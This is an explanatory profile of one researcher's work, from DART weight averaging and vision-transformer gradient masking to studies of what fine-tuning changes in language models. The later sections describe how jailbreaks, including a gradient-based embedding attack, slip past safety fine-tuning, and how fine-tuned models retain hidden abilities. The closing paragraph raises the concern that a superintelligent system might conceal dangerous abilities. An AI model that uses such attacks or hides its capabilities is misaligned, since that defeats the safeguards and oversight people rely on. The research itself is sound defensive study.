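The main CIFAR-100 run lasts 600 epochs. For the first 300, a single network trains with Mixed-Training, which brings it into a basin of good solutions. DART then makes three copies, or branches, and trains one on AutoAugment, one on Cutout and one on CutMix. After 50 epochs, it averages them and copies the result back into every branch:

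θ = ⅓ · ( θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ ), then θ₁ = θ₂ = θ₃ = θ

DART averages the branches' weights at epochs 350, 400, 450, 500, 550 and 600, and the last average is the finished network. The learning rate falls along a cosine curve from 0.1 to almost zero. It has halved by the time the branches first separate and is below 0.002 in the final round.

Each branch trains on only a third of the data, so using three branches does not triple the computation. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so a branch processes about 16,700 per epoch. Over six rounds, each branch gets the equivalent of 100 full passes through the data, and the three together get 300. Including the training outside these rounds, the whole run processes as many images as 600 epochs of ordinary training. For the baselines, the team used the best result from 200, 400 or 600 epochs, since ordinary training can produce worse results if it continues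 too long.

### Why averaging might suppress noise

The team's theory uses a toy model that Ruoqi Shen, Sébastien Bubeck and Suriya Gunasekar published in 2022. Each image has two patches. One contains y·v, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and v is one of K possible features. The other contains random noise with variance σ²/d in each of its d dimensions. Many images share a feature, but each noise patch belongs to only one image. A network can fit an image by learning its feature or by memorizing its noise, but only learning the feature helps with new images.

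The network has one layer. Let g be the strength of its response to a patch. Early in training, g grows in proportion to g^(q−1), where q is at least 3 and sets the shape of the activation function. The growth is also proportional to ρ for a feature that appears in a fraction ρ of the images, and to σ²/n for one noise patch among n images. If the weights start at random with standard deviation σ₀, the learning times are roughly:

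feature: 1 / ( ρ · σ₀^(q−2) )

noise: n / ( σ₀^(q−2) · σ^q )

With 1,000 images and σ^q = 20, the network takes as long to memorize a noise patch as to learn a feature found in 2% of the images, so it memorizes noise before it learns any rarer feature.

Jain and colleagues derive three propositions about DART in this setting. For Proposition 1, they assume that there are as many branches as features and that each augmentation turns every feature into a different one. All the features then become equally common, so the averaged network learns each in a time proportional to K, which speeds up learning for rare features and slows it for common ones.

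Proposition 2 assumes that the noise in each branch is independent. Averaging m independent noise terms divides their variance by m. Only one of the m branches then pushes the average towards any given noise patch, so the team concludes that memorizing the patch takes m times as long.

Proposition 3 adds an average partway through training, at epoch T. Memorizing a noise patch then takes until T plus a further

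n · m^(q−2) · d^((q−2)/2) / σ^(2q−2)

The factor m^(q−2) in this formula should be m^((q−2)/2). The proof divides the standard deviation of the noise by m, but averaging m independent terms divides it by √m. With three branches, the correction changes the predicted delay little, because most of the delay comes from d, which the team assumes is much larger than n².

A bigger problem is that the result assumes the branches have independent noise. This is unlikely, because all branches share the first 300 epochs and then restart from the same weights every 50. Averaging cannot remove anything the network memorized before the branches separated. If the noise in each pair of branches has a correlation of 0.5, averaging three branches lowers its variance by a third, compared with two-thirds if the noise were independent. Jain and colleagues exclude SWA and SWAD from the result because, they say,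 nearby points in one training run do not have independent noise.

Averaging also weakens useful features. If only one of three branches has learned a feature, the average keeps a third of it, just as it keeps a third of any noise that only one branch memorized. Further training may make up for this because, by the growth rates above, a feature that many images share should recover faster than noise from one image. Jain and colleagues do not make this argument, but it would explain why repeating the cycle helps.

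The toy model also leaves out most of what makes averaging difficult in practice, because it is closer to logistic regression than to a ResNet. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues found that averaging the weights of separately trained logistic regression models, which have a single layer, already works well, and that their own version of repeated averaging helps only deep networks.

Another possible explanation is flatness, which Jain uses when summarizing DART on the website. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The team trained two networks on CIFAR-100, one with DART and one normally, using only simple crops and flips as data augmentation. When they added random noise to the weights, the loss averaged 0.294 for the DART network and 1.090 for the other.

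### When to average

The team tested the timing of the averaging on CIFAR-100 with WideResNet-28-10. In one experiment, it trained a network for 50 epochs, split it into branches, kept the learning rate at 0.1 and averaged the branches just once. The longer the branches had trained apart, the worse the average was, and at epoch 500 its accuracy was zero. In normal DART runs, averaging at any interval from 10 to 80 epochs worked about equally well.

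Averaging too early is less harmful. A run that averaged from the beginning finished only 0.22 points behind one with 300 epochs of common training. Early averages perform poorly because the branches are not yet in a common basin, and the high learning rate soon moves the network away from any flat region that averaging finds.

Separate training has a similar limit in fine-tuned models. According to *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), Horoi and colleagues showed in 2025 that these models merge less well if they have trained too long. They traced this to difficult examples that each model had memorized and that merging discarded. In DART's theory, by contrast, losing memorized detail is a benefit.

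### Results on familiar kinds of data

The table shows test accuracy in percent for Mixed-Training and DART, both with a running average of the weights. Networks must distinguish car models in Stanford Cars and bird species in CUB-200.

| Dataset and network | Mixed-Training | DART |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 97.08 | 97.14 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 97.69 | 97.96 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 82.25 | 82.89 |
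| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 85.57 | 86.46 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 79.06 | 79.20 |
| Stanford Cars, ResNet-50 | 90.88 | 91.95 |
| CUB-200, ResNet-50 | 81.72 | 82.83 |

The 0.89-point gain on CIFAR-100 with the larger network is much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.12 points. The ImageNet gain is only 0.14 points, and the team gives no standard deviation for it. When every branch used the same augmentation on ImageNet, DART gained 0.41 points over ordinary training, but its final accuracy of 78.96% was lower than when the branches used different augmentations.

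Most of DART's gain on CIFAR-100 came from repeated averaging rather than from training each branch on a different augmentation. Giving all three branches the same mixed augmentation produced 86.13% accuracy, which accounts for 0.56 of the 0.89-point gain. Using different augmentations added the other 0.33 points.

DART was also less accurate than the ensemble that inspired it. On ResNet-18, an ensemble of three specialists, each trained for 200 epochs, reached 83.61%, while DART reached 82.89% with about the same total amount of training. But DART needs only one network at test time. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which searches for flat minima directly, did better than DART on the larger network, scoring 87.05% with mixed augmentation. Combining SAM with DART gave 87.26%.

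### Results on unfamiliar domains

DomainBed, a benchmark by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, standardizes tests of domain generalization. Each of its datasets contains several kinds of image, called domains. PACS, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes, and TerraIncognita has wildlife photographs from four camera locations. Each domain serves once as the test domain while the network trains on the others, and the dataset's score is the average across these tests.

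For these tests, DART starts from ImageNet-pretrained weights, which replace the common training phase. It uses four branches, or six on the largest dataset, DomainNet, and averages their weights every 1,000 steps. One branch draws equally on all training domains. On most datasets, each of the others takes half its images from one favoured domain and the rest from a mixture. The team had also tried training branches on a single domain each, but they performed worse.

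| Method (accuracy, %) | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| DART | 78.5 | 87.3 | 70.1 | 48.7 | 45.8 | 66.1 |
| SWAD | 79.1 | 88.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| DART with SWAD | 80.3 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 51.3 | 47.1 | 67.9 |

DART improves on plain training by 2.8 points on average, but SWAD alone does better with a single training run. Adding DART to SWAD gains another point. These DART runs used more computation than the baselines, whose scores the team copied from earlier papers. On OfficeHome, the team also trained SWAD for longer, but it soon stopped improving, so extra computation alone probably does not explain the gain there.

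Some of the improvement over plain training may come from weak baselines. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a new run of plain training that reached 49.0% on TerraIncognita, slightly above DART without SWAD. On OfficeHome, the new run scored 67.1%, three points below DART.

The team got its highest OfficeHome score with CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. MIRO, a method for preserving pretrained features, scored 83.3% with CLIP. Adding SWAD raised this to 84.80%, and then adding DART raised it to 87.37%.

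### Replication and related methods

Repeated averaging of parallel copies predates DART. *Don't Use Large Mini-Batches, Use Local SGD* (2018) introduced post-local SGD, which trains a network normally at first, then trains several copies of it and periodically averages their weights. The method was meant to fix the poor generalization of large-batch training. It generalized as well as small-batch training and reached flatter minima than large-batch training did. DART is very similar when all its branches use the same augmentation, but Jain and colleagues do not cite the 2018 paper. In *Why (and When) does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?* (2023), Gu found that such averaging improves generalization only with a small learning rate and long enough training. DART's gains also appear mostly near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

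Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues developed an almost identical method, PAPA-all, at about the same time as DART. They also tried to replicate DART on ResNet-18. The code Jain and colleagues released has commands only for domain generalization, so Jolicoeur-Martineau's team had to guess some settings. Their replication reached 97.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost exactly the published figure. On CIFAR-100 it reached 82.30%, below the published 82.89% and about level with the original Mixed-Training baseline of 82.25%.

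This casts some doubt on DART's gain for small networks, but Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues did not rerun the baseline with their own settings. They also describe DART as waiting until halfway through training to average weights, and do not mention the common training phase. If they trained their three networks separately for the first 300 epochs, they omitted the step that puts the branches in the same basin.

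Their other experiments more strongly support repeated averaging in general. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs, averaging them every few epochs, and the merged network scored 81.77%. A single network trained for 3,000 epochs with the same range of augmentations scored 79.88%.

In *Lookaround Optimizer*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) also average copies trained on different augmentations, but they start averaging at the beginning of training and do it more often. They report 83.16% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and suggest that frequent averaging explains their lead over DART's published 82.89%. But in the PAPA replication, the timing of the averages made little difference.

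*WASH* (2024), which introduces a method where networks exchange randomly chosen weights during training, omits a comparison with DART because of DART's "generally inferior" performance relative to PAPA. The evidence for that is weak, since PAPA scored 82.45% on CIFAR-100 in the replication, and its 0.15-point lead over DART was within the variation between runs.

Weight averaging has since become common in language models, often in simpler forms. *MergeMix* (2026) averages models trained on different subjects to find a good mixture of training data, then averages 16 checkpoints to make the final model. ColD Fusion, described in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), is closer to DART. Its participants repeatedly fine-tune a shared model on their own data and average the results, without exchanging the data.

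### DomainBed since 2023

Weight averaging remains competitive on DomainBed. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists SWAD, a weight-averaging method, at 88.1% on PACS, ahead of a 2025 method at 86.5%. According to *High-Rate Mixout* (2025), ensembles and averages of several networks generally lead the benchmark but take a lot of compute to train. The versions tested there combine 18 networks.

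Larger pretrained networks have raised scores further. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports an average of 68.94% for SWAD with a vision transformer, about a point above DART combined with SWAD on ResNet-50. *SHED* (2026) reports 87.7% on OfficeHome with CLIP, barely above DART's best result from 2023. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026), a larger CLIP network reaches 88.8% on OfficeHome and 98.5% on PACS without any labels from the test domains. That test does not follow DomainBed's training procedure, but the results suggest that CLIP already handles much of the data that is meant to be unfamiliar in the benchmark.

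Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, split DomainBed's test images by how well pretraining had covered them. Recent methods did very well on the well-covered images, but every method they evaluated struggled on the rest. All of DART's DomainBed runs started from pretrained weights, so its average scores do not separately measure how much it helps with images that pretraining covered poorly.

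## From robust image classifiers to what fine-tuning changes, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, Jain completed a master's degree in Varanasi and left the Bangalore lab for David Krueger's AI safety lab at the University of Cambridge, with funding from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. In October 2023, Jain moved to Five AI, a self-driving software company, and the Torr Vision Group at Oxford, to work with Puneet Dokania. Jain began a fellowship at Microsoft Research India under Navin Goyal in July 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page lists Jain in the 2025 class of the Vitalik Buterin fellowship, which supports doctoral research on the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

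At Cambridge, Jain moved from training better image classifiers to studying what training changes inside language models. One more robustness paper appeared in 2024, and it too looked for a cause inside the network.

### Gradient masking in vision transformers

Jain and Dutta, in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, presented at CVPR 2024, asked why standard attacks seem weak against this kind of network. A vision transformer divides an image into patches. In each attention block, it computes how much information every patch should take from every other:

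Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax( λ · QKᵀ / √d ) · V

Multiplying the queries Q by the keys K gives a score for each pair of patches, and V holds the information that the patches exchange. Each query has length d. Jain and Dutta added the scaling factor λ, which is 1 in an ordinary network.

The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights add up to one. If the highest score exceeds the next by Δ, the second weight is e^(−Δ) times the first. In single-precision arithmetic, e^(−Δ) rounds to zero once Δ passes about 103. The attention weights are then exactly one and zero, and no gradient passes through them. An attacker can no longer use gradients to calculate how changing a pixel would change the attention weights, which is a form of gradient masking.

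Yunrui Yu and Cheng-Zhong Xu had described the same rounding error, called underflow, in a classifier's output softmax. A transformer also has a softmax in every attention block. Jain and Dutta found gaps of up to about 40 in the first block of a normally trained ViT-B16, a standard vision transformer, and gaps in the hundreds in the last block.

Their remedy, Adaptive Attention Scaling, gives each block its own λ and adjusts these factors before the attack begins. The adjustment maximizes a version of LPIPS, the perceptual distance Jain had used in Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training. This version compares the network's features for the same image before and after rescaling. An ordinary attack then runs on the rescaled network. Jain and Dutta also built the adjustment into adversarial training, repeating it every few epochs.

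The table shows accuracy in percent for ViT-B16 on CIFAR-10, at a bound of 8/255. PGD-100 is PGD with 100 steps.

| Training | Clean | PGD-100 | PGD-100 with scaling | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.14 | 59.12 | 54.24 | 53.14 |
| The same, with scaling in training | 85.32 | 58.12 | 57.78 | 56.61 |
| TRADES-AWP | 86.21 | 60.48 | 56.84 | 56.03 |
| The same, with scaling in training | 87.10 | 59.78 | 58.41 | 57.73 |

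Scaling makes PGD almost as damaging as AutoAttack with much less computation, but it also changes the network being tested. On the network that Jain and Dutta used to develop the attack, clean accuracy fell from 87.43% to 87.31%, so some of the extra errors may come from the rescaling itself. Generating attacks on the rescaled network and testing them on the original would separate the two effects. The six-point gap between PGD and AutoAttack for plain training is weak evidence of a fault specific to transformers, because one of the Bangalore team's convolutional networks had a five-point gap.

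Attacks with very large bounds provide better evidence of masking. If an attacker can change an image almost freely, accuracy should fall to zero. Under 20-step PGD, the plainly trained transformer still classified some images correctly at a bound of 100/255, while the network trained with scaling fell to zero accuracy at 65/255.

Jain and Dutta conjecture that underflow is the cause, although Jain's CV says they demonstrated it. Gradients through a softmax become tiny long before they round to zero. When the top two scores differ by 20, the second weight is already about two billionths of the first. Shrinking the scores would therefore help whether or not the gradients underflow. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with one of their results. Multiplying every score by 0.0001, which should make attention nearly uniform, lowered clean accuracy by only 1.2 points. If this network hardly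 depends on where it attends, hiding the attention gradients should not protect it much.

The training result doesn't depend on the explanation, because AutoAttack tests the finished network with whatever scales it has. Robust accuracy rose by 3.47 points with plain training and 1.70 points with TRADES-AWP. But the best ViT-B16 only matched DAJAT's WideResNet-34-10, which reached 57.81% without the ImageNet pretraining and synthetic images that the transformer used.

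### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

A fine-tuned model may stop showing an ability because it has lost the ability or because it has learned not to use it. In the Cambridge project, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases in small transformers whose abilities they had chosen. They trained some models on strings from a formal grammar, a set of rules for generating text. They built others with Tracr, a tool that converts a short program directly into a transformer's weights.

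The main task was counting letters. In one setting, 99.9% of the pretraining examples for this task asked the model to count the letter a, and almost all the rest asked for b. Fine-tuning then trained the model to count only b. Some of the fine-tuning examples contained one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a, as before, and adding one.

Jain and Kirk's team call such an addition a wrapper. If f is the old ability and g is the small step added on top, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)). The model appears to have a new ability, but its answers are wrong on strings where the shortcut fails.

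Three tests suggested that the old ability was still there. In models fine-tuned with a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and damaged performance on the new task. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's intermediate outputs, could still predict the number of a's. The third test, reverse fine-tuning, trained the model on its original task again and measured how quickly it recovered.

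Recovery took between 100 and 1,000 steps if the model had seen plenty of b during pretraining. If b had been rare, so that fine-tuning relied on the shortcut, recovery took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had started out counting b needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a, and managed it only at the higher learning rate. The abstract's description of revival after "only a few gradient steps" therefore fits the first case much better than the second, where the team found wrappers.

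At the higher learning rate, the probes sometimes recovered less of the old count. In the Tracr model, fine-tuning at a high rate on data that offered no shortcut changed which letters the model attended to. The results are therefore stronger evidence about fine-tuning at low learning rates, which is common in practice, than about fine-tuning in general.

The team also tested models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write them again. One version started with twists in 12% of its stories and reached 56% after 30 steps. A model that had never seen twists also started at 12% but reached only 31%. Nearly every percentage in this comparison is a multiple of one-sixteenth, so the samples were probably small. The training loss is stronger evidence, since it fell within 30 to 300 steps to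 a level that the comparison models never reached.

Later research on larger models partly fits this picture. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves a strong bias in a model's activations, which researchers can use to identify the subject. But even a small wrapper may affect behavior outside the task that produced it. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century.

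### What safety fine-tuning changes

At Five AI, Jain applied the same approach to models trained to refuse harmful requests. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built toy requests from two parts, an operation and something to perform it on. Neither part is unsafe by itself. For example, a request to design a bomb is unsafe, but a request to design a bicycle is harmless and a question about the history of bombs is usually fine.

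In the toy version, a grammar produces two groups of strings. Of the ten operations used in safety training, eight are safe with the first group and only two with the second. The model learns to carry out safe requests and to answer unsafe ones with a "null" token that stands for refusal. The team compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model only on the preferred answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses rejected answers and makes the preferred ones relatively more likely. Unlearning adds a term that directly raises the loss on the rejected answers.

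The team then subtracted the weights before safety fine-tuning, W, from the weights after it. For an internal activation a, the layer's new output is:

( W + ΔW ) · a = W·a + ΔW·a

For safe requests, ΔW·a was close to zero, so the layer's output barely changed. For unsafe requests, it was larger and pointed in directions that the original weights hardly used. This separated safe and unsafe requests into clusters, especially in the later layers. After safety fine-tuning, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the variance among unsafe activations, compared with 12% among safe ones.

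The team found support for the idea that ΔW causes the refusals by setting the weights to W + α·ΔW and varying α. Raising α from 0 to 1 moved the clusters further apart. Raising it above 1 made the model trained with supervised fine-tuning more resistant to jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around safety training, and the model still performed well on safe requests.

The same analysis offers an explanation of why jailbreaks work. ΔW had little effect on successful jailbreaks, and their activations resembled those of safe requests. Some similarity was bound to appear, because the team analysed only successful attacks, and a model about to comply must differ internally from one about to refuse. The more informative findings are that the similarity grew with the strength of the attack and that the missing response could be traced to ΔW. Even against a model trained with DPO, success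 rates ranged from 31.5% to 97.2%, depending on the attack type.

Jain and Lubana's team found similar clusters when it compared the pretrained versions of Meta's Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions. The two versions of each model differ in more than safety training, so the toy experiments isolate its effect better. *NeuroBreak* (2025) later applied a related idea, improving resistance to jailbreaks by updating only the neurons it had identified as important for safety.

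### Evidence for and against continuity

Neither fine-tuning paper cites any of Jain's robustness papers, so any continuity between that work and the language model research has to be in the methods. When the wrapper paper mentions weight averaging as a way to adapt models, for example, it cites other work but not DART. By contrast, the vision transformer paper cites Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training and reuses its perceptual distance.

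The use of toy data is the link between the earlier and later papers that Jain comes closest to stating. "I believe in using toy setups to develop hypotheses," Jain writes on the website, adding that the hypotheses should then be tested at scale. Both fine-tuning papers follow this plan. The earlier team had also used toy models with known features, in Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training and in DART, but it had borrowed them to explain its methods mathematically. In the later papers, the main experiment uses toy data. The website text was written after both papers, so it is poor evidence of what Jain thought in Bangalore.

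The wrapper paper's shortcut is close to what the earlier papers call a spurious feature. But when it discusses how models exploit such features, the wrapper paper cites *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, a 2022 paper by Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues, rather than the earlier papers. Lubana, Robert Dick, Krueger and Hidenori Tanaka worked on both *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* and the wrapper paper.

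One attack in the safety fine-tuning paper has a more direct connection to Jain's earlier work on robustness. It adds extra vectors to the input and optimizes them using the model's gradients. Jain and colleagues describe it as "akin to standard adversarial attacks in vision" and cite the 2018 paper on adversarial training by Madry and colleagues. They based it directly on a 2023 study of language models by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, so the project could have used it even without Jain. But Jain had already worked with attacks of this kind for three years.

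Reverse fine-tuning also resembles a strong attack, since both can expose what a weaker test misses. A better attack can show that a network only looked robust because of gradient masking, and retraining can show that a wrapper was hiding an ability that seemed absent. This parallel is an inference, since the wrapper paper does not draw it. The paper does point to several other groups that proposed similar retraining tests at around the same time, so Jain's CV gives it too much credit by describing reverse fine-tuning as "the staple method for evaluating unlearning".

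Adversarial training has not transferred easily from image classifiers to language models. According to *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, it often fails against new jailbreaks, partly because researchers struggle to define what an attacker might realistically do. With images, they can largely define this by setting a bound on the perturbation.

The test of sensitivity to small input changes has the clearest documented origin. For each input x, the safety fine-tuning paper measures the size of the gradient of the model's highest output score:

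sensitivity at x = ‖ ∇ₓ f(x) ‖₂

A small value means that slight changes to the input barely alter the score. Safety fine-tuning lowered this value for unsafe requests and raised it for safe ones. The paper calls the measure a standard tool from the study of adversarial attacks and cites two papers from that field. For measuring it input by input, it cites a 2019 paper by Amartya Sanyal, Philip Torr and Dokania, all three of whom also co-wrote the safety fine-tuning paper. The idea therefore came from robustness research, but quite possibly through Jain's new colleagues.

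Jain's earlier work also gives a reason for caution, since small gradients can be a sign of gradient masking. But the team checked its conclusion with attacks, which succeeded less often against models trained with DPO or unlearning than against those trained with supervised fine-tuning.

In its use of weight geometry, the safety fine-tuning paper resembles DART mostly in technique. DART averages networks, which requires a low loss barrier between them. The safety fine-tuning paper moves along a straight line between two sets of weights to see how refusals change, and calls this an intervention "via linear connectivity". Jain lists mode connectivity among current interests and had gained practice with it through DART. But the paper's purpose is closer to that of Lubana's earlier work, which used the geometry of weights to study what networks learn.

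Lubana co-authored both fine-tuning papers, and the wrapper paper's statement of contributions is the best evidence that the new direction came from new collaborators. According to that statement, Lubana conceived the project and developed its hypotheses, with input from Robert Kirk. Jain and Lubana together produced the first design of the grammar and Tracr experiments and did the pruning and reverse fine-tuning analysis. Jain then led the experiments.

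New collaborators cannot account for everything. Jain also looked for the internal cause of a misleading result in the vision transformer paper, which has neither Lubana nor anyone from the Bangalore team as a co-author. But that paper appeared a year after Jain moved to Cambridge and may reflect what Jain was learning there, which weakens the point.

Jain's interest in how networks learn over time goes back at least to the summer of 2021, when Jain worked at the Technical University of Munich on the learning dynamics of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress data and reconstruct it. Two years later, DART's theory compared how fast a network learns features with how fast it memorizes noise. At Microsoft, Jain studied lottery tickets, small parts of a network that can learn a task well by themselves. According to Jain's CV, the neurons in these parts are already partly aligned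 with the final model before training, which makes them grow faster.

Jain's public statements about AI risk relate more closely to the fine-tuning work. In an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute, Jain argues that it is hard to establish what language models can do because they sometimes show an ability only in very specific situations. Jain worries that a superintelligent system could hide dangerous abilities in the same way and that people could lose control of it. The statement presents research on safety fine-tuning as a way to understand why fine-tuning alone does not make models safe enough, and it does not mention image classifiers. A later profile from the institute returns to the older theme of generalization, describing Jain as studying how learning dynamics and a network's state before training help it generalize. According to the profile, Jain believes that understanding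 generalization is critical to aligning models with human values.
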